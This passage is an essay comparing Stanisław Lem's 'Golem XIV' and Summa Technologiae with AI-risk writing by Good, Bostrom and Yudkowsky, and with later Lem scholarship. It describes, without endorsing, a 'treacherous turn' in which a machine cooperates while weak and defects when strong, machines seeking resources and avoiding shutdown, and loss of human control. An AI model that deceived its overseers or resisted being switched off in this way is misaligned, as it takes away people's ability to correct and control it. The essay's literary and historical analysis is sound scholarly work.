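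Lem's general explains that nobody can directly build a mind greater than his own, any more than Baron Münchhausen could pull himself out of a swamp by his hair. One can only make an embryo that grows, and it will grow only above a certain threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement a machine makes to itself leads on average to 0.9 further improvements. The first improvement then starts a series of about ten in total before the process dies out. If the figure is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. Both calculations assume that the figure stays the same, but later improvements may be harder to find.

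Turing had already compared minds to atomic piles in 1950, though he was thinking of how one idea sets off others. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic form of the argument. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities would design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *Summa Technologiae* had come out a year earlier and took the idea of an intelligence amplifier from W. Ross Ashby's work of the 1950s, so it owed nothing to Good's paper. By 1973 Lem could have read Good, but he could also have reached the idea from Ashby and Turing alone.

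Most people now meet the subject in the form the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term "treacherous turn" for a machine that cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong. Lem had described an instance of this forty-one years earlier, in Golem's silent rebuilding. Bostrom also warns of "mind crime", in which a machine creates and discards simulated minds that can suffer. Lem had described this earlier too, with Dobb's computer and Trurl's box.

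But they disagree on the central question. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that an intelligent machine will normally protect the goal it has, because changing it would make that goal less likely to be achieved. On this view, a Golem that truly wanted American supremacy would have pursued it with great skill. Patch and the witness expect a machine to lose such a goal as it becomes more intelligent. Lem's plot fits Bostrom's theory if the builders failed to instil the goal, but his characters' explanation does not.

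Bostrom also argues that machines with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Lem came close to this idea with the dome and the stars, but nobody in the story concludes that a merely curious machine might want the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky put the idea bluntly in 2008, writing that an AI need not hate people to use their atoms for something else. Lem's flies are an earlier, milder form of this.

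Lem also failed to foresee that companies would sell copies of their machines to anyone. His superintelligence is a single machine in a single building, built by a government for war. He treats the loss of control as inevitable, and the people in "Golem XIV" do nothing useful after Patch's warning except listen. Wiener, by contrast, told his readers to check the purpose they put into a machine, and Bostrom wrote several chapters on methods of control.

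### His readers

Few of the people who later worried about superintelligence seem to have got the idea from Lem. In *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014), the science writer Lee Billings recalls taking fragments of *Summa Technologiae* to the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where he met Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel. He asked around and found that very few attendees knew the book or its author. This is one man's impression of one conference, but the lack of a complete English translation until 2013 supports it.

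Lem's stories had been easier to find. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted "Non Serviam" in their anthology *The Mind's I* in 1981, and "Golem XIV" came out in English in 1984. Philosophers of mind therefore had access to some of his work, and a few of his images may have spread without credit to him. But the later writers could have reached similar ideas without borrowing from him, since both they and Lem had read Wiener and Turing.

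Scholars of Lem now read him alongside the literature on AI risk. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, cite Bostrom's book and use the robot societies of *The Cyberiad*, Lem's collection of comic tales about robots, to ask what happens when people entrust their lives to AI. They doubt that the result will be "an AI-driven nirvana". Sobota (2022), in *Stanisława Lema wizja człowieka przyszłości*, finds that Lem cared less about future machines than about what would become of human beings. Billings takes Golem's prediction that "in casting off man, man will save himself" as Lem's own view, and thinks it too hopeful because people may prefer to stagnate. But Lem wrote about his disagreements with Golem, so the prediction is weak evidence of Lem's hopes.

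The philosopher Bogna Konior does not treat Lem as a moralist. Konior (2023) describes the *Summa* as a detached look at technology's part in human evolution, and suggests that the ocean in his novel *Solaris* could be a model for AI design that does not put people at the centre. In *Existential Technologies*, Konior contrasts Lem with the philosopher William MacAskill, who urges people to act now for the benefit of distant generations. Lem thought that moral codes change too much over such spans, and that civilisations produce too many unintended effects, for anyone to steer that far ahead. This is a reasonable warning against confidence about the next million years, but a poor reason to ignore a danger twenty years away, when people can still guess what their grandchildren will object to.

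Brown makes the largest claim, that Lem anticipated the deep learning revolution. The evidence is that in 1964 Lem preferred machines that grow and work "more or less" well to machines that follow strict logic, and cited perceptrons, simple networks that learn from examples. But perceptrons already existed, so Lem showed good judgement in backing an existing approach, rather than predicting a new one, when many specialists favoured explicit rules.

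Brown also likens today's chatbots to a gramophone that Lem imagined, which holds a hundred trillion recorded answers and understands none of them. The comparison is unfair to both chatbots and Lem, because chatbots do not look up stored answers, and Lem knew that such a device would fail as soon as a question referred back to an earlier one. In his example, the designer improves the device step by step until it can reason, and no one can point to a step at which it becomes conscious.

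Lem was right that people would grow such machines without fully understanding them. He also expected them to be free of the baggage of human evolution, but language systems learn from what people have written and pick up human manners, jokes and prejudices. They resemble Golem most in a trait that the foreword mentions only in passing. The scientist writes that Golem has no character of its own but can take on any character it likes through contact with people.
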